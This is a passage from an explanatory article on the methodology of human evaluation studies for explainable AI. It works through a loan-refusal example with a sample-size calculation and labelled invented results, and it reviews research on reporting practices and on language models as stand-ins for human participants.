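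A different goal could reverse the results. If applicants had to find a false record, the counterfactual would probably help them no more than the placebo. In *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023) recommend choosing the goal and audience first, and registering the hypotheses, materials and analysis plan before collecting data. Otherwise researchers could try several goals and report only the one that favours their explanation.

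**Ratings.** Participants rate how well they understand the refusal after reading the letter, and again after the tasks. They don't find out whether their answers were right, since this could influence the second rating. Stumpf and colleagues suggest measuring confidence as well, and analysing questions individually instead of only adding up the scores. A total could hide that most people failed the same question.

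Recruiting the right people may be harder than writing the questions. Stumpf and colleagues outline a similar study of a hiring system, with job applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs such as a union. They suggest that people recruited online could play the applicants, but doubt that this would work for hiring managers. Even someone playing Ana may read the letter less carefully than she would, because they don't need the loan.

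### Before anyone reads a letter

The researchers need to know what relevant expertise participants already have. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis, because most studies omit some of this. In the loan study, the researchers would ask about experience with lending and automated systems, and give a short arithmetic test. A single question about AI would not be enough. Of Hong and Roth's 28 participants, 18 gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI.

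To learn participants' prior mental models, the researchers can ask which of two invented applicants the lender would approve, and why. Since asking can change a mental model, the researchers should ask only a random half of participants, to see whether the question affects later answers.

The researchers should also consider background when they assign letters. They can divide each group into people who did well and people who did badly on the arithmetic test, then assign letters at random within each part. Otherwise, the formula could go by chance to most of the people who are good at arithmetic.

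### How many people the study needs

Suppose that 60% of applicants without an explanation predict correctly, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 75% with the formula. If each person answers once, the number of people needed for each letter is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.60 and *p*₂ is 0.75. The value 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a difference in 5% of studies when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is

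7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 = 149

With four letters and three groups, the study needs 12 × 149 = 1,788 people.

If people who don't know the answer guess, and half of them guess right, a rise of 15 percentage points from 60% to 75% correct means that the share who know the answer rose by 30 points, from 20% to 50%. At 60% correct, 20% know the answer and another 40% guess it right.

Other aims require more people:

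- To detect a rise from 60% to 67.5%, the researchers need about 640 people per letter.
- To compare three letters with no explanation while keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5%, they need about 200.
- To show that the formula helps one group more than another, they need about 316 per letter in each group, if it raises one group from 60% to 75% and leaves the other at 60%.

Researchers often overlook the last of these. To show that the formula helps officers more than applicants, they have to test the difference between the two effects directly. Finding a statistically significant effect for officers but not for applicants isn't enough, because the effects might be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

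Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one officer are worth less than one answer from each of ten officers. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten questions each would reduce the requirement to

149 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 ≈ 42 people per letter

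The study would still need 168 loan officers.

### Invented results and how to report them

The results in this table are invented. They assume 150 people per letter in each group.

| Invented result | No explanation | Placebo | Counterfactual | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts disclosed, out of ten | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Applicants** | | | | |
| Correct predictions | 60% | 59% | 50% | 75% |
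| Knew how to get the loan | 30% | 31% | 84% | 66% |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| **Loan officers** | | | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 63% | 62% | 88% |
| Correctly accepted or checked a result | 54% | 55% | 53% | 83% |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| **Auditors** | | | | |
| Correct predictions | 61% | 62% | 60% | 93% |
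| Correctly judged the policy | 8% | 9% | 11% | 91% |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The formula is best for officers and auditors on every measure. For applicants, it is best on transparency and interpretability, but the counterfactual is best on intelligibility and in the ratings. Applicants rated the placebo slightly higher than the formula, so a lender that looked only at ratings might send them an uninformative letter.

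The counterfactual discloses more than the placebo, yet applicants who read it made fewer correct predictions. They may have concluded that everyone needs three years in the job. The researchers could check whether most of the errors were about the two applicants for whom that belief is false. But the 95% interval for the comparison with no explanation runs from 21 points worse to 1 point better, so the researchers should not report that the counterfactual harms people's predictions.

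A total score would hide most of this, and either letter could score higher depending on which results the researchers include. The data don't determine which choice is right. If the researchers convert the applicants' four results to scales from 0 to 100 and average them, the formula scores 75 and the counterfactual 56. If they leave out transparency because they think applicants care only about what they can do with a letter, the counterfactual scores 71 and the formula 66.

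The researchers could instead report each result with its group, task and uncertainty:

- The formula disclosed all ten facts about the calculation, and the counterfactual disclosed one.
- Among applicants, the formula raised correct predictions by 15 points compared with no explanation (95% interval 5 to 25).
- Among applicants who wanted a loan, 18 points more knew what to do with the counterfactual than with the formula (95% interval 8 to 28).

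The lender could then send auditors the formula and applicants the counterfactual. The study did not test putting both in the applicants' letter, and some applicants might stop reading when they reached the formula.

### What researchers usually do

Most published studies are smaller and mix their measures more. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024), a review in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 73 papers that reported 77 user studies. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample. Four used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but three of them changed its statements or rating scale, and the fourth gave no details.

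Two studies of the same kind of explanation can disagree without anyone knowing why. Kim and colleagues point out that one study may find that explanations increase trust and another that they don't, because the users differed or the researchers measured trust differently.

Half of the papers tested intended users on a real task. The 26 studies with expert users had an average of 24 participants, and the largest had 124. By the formula above, which is only rough for such small groups, two groups of 12 are just enough to detect a rise from 60% to 100%. A lender can therefore learn very little from a study of this size that finds no difference.

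Kim and colleagues found that researchers had measured 30 different properties. Trust in the system was the most common, measured in 46 studies, perhaps partly because "trust" was one of their search terms. Their classification does not separate the three criteria. It puts predicting a model's output and rating one's understanding under the same heading, and treats transparency as something users perceive. Their definition of an end-user leaves out people affected by a decision, so it would include the loan officer but not Ana.

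Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers found) had tested an explanation method on people.

This figure is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may describe a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. They note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences found user tests in about one in five. The true share is uncertain, but both counts suggest that most papers have no user test.

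Existing tests are often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether people thought a method was explainable. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and reported sample sizes given without justification and conclusions that went beyond the people tested.

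Replication is also rare in explainable AI, according to a talk by Nava Tintarev that Stumpf and colleagues summarised. It matters because results can change with a study's design. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes in some versions but not in others. Anyone who had read only the first experiment might have recommended hiding the weights.

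Researchers could first replicate the loan study with the same letters and new people, to see whether the original result was due to chance. They could then use another lender's formula, to see whether the result depends on how easy the original formula is to calculate.

### Language models as participants

Because human participants are expensive to recruit, researchers have tried to replace them with language models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat a study of explanations about alcohol limits and chemical safety. For the two best models, six of nine statistical comparisons led to the same conclusion as in the human study. The models did best on predictions and worst on questions about confidence.

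*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) reported a larger test with 14 models and adaptations of five human studies. It mainly compared how people and models ranked the explanations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.65, and all 14 models had a positive average across the five studies.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, half of which correlate positively with the human order, so a model that ranked them at random would get a positive result half the time. In the study of how explanations help people improve a model, two recent Claude models had correlations of −0.50.

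The fifth study is the closest to Ana's case, but its figure measures something else. The models rated how willing they would be to follow plans for getting a loan, and Kenny and colleagues calculated how strongly these ratings favored plans that required smaller changes, finding correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. People in the original study preferred such plans only moderately, so a model with a higher correlation was not necessarily more like them.

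Kenny and colleagues also explain when models can rank explanations correctly despite getting the scores wrong. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the amounts by which a model's scores differ from them. The model is certain to preserve the order if

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*h*₁ − *h*₂|

A language model that scores 20 points higher than applicants with both letters still ranks the letters correctly. But a model is likely to be much better than applicants at arithmetic, which helps it more with the formula than with the counterfactual. In the invented results, 84% of applicants knew how to get the loan with the counterfactual and 66% with the formula. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with the counterfactual and 97% with the formula. Its scores are then 11 and 31 points too high, and the 20-point difference between these errors is larger than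 the 18-point difference between applicants' scores. Researchers who relied on the model would choose the formula, although applicants did better with the counterfactual.

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations as if it were a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with people's. The model rated transparency and faithfulness, among other qualities, but it could not compare the explanation with the program because it received only a description of the system, the explanation and, for single decisions, the result and some of the data.

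Simulated participants may also be too similar. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared ratings by 14 language models with those of 216 people and found that the people disagreed with each other significantly more than the models did. Researchers who used simulated ratings to choose a sample size would probably recruit too few people.

Language models are more useful before the main study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes reading the models' reasoning to test whether different groups would interpret a question the same way. In the loan study, this might show that "new in the job" could mean either no completed years or any time under two years. Kenny and colleagues suggest using models to help choose which explanations to test on people. *Large Language Models* (2024), a statistical framework for using such models in economics, recommends collecting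 at least some real responses, so that simulated ones add to the human data instead of replacing it. If the lender had ten possible letters and could test only four, models could help it choose, provided it also tested one or two of the letters they ranked lowest.
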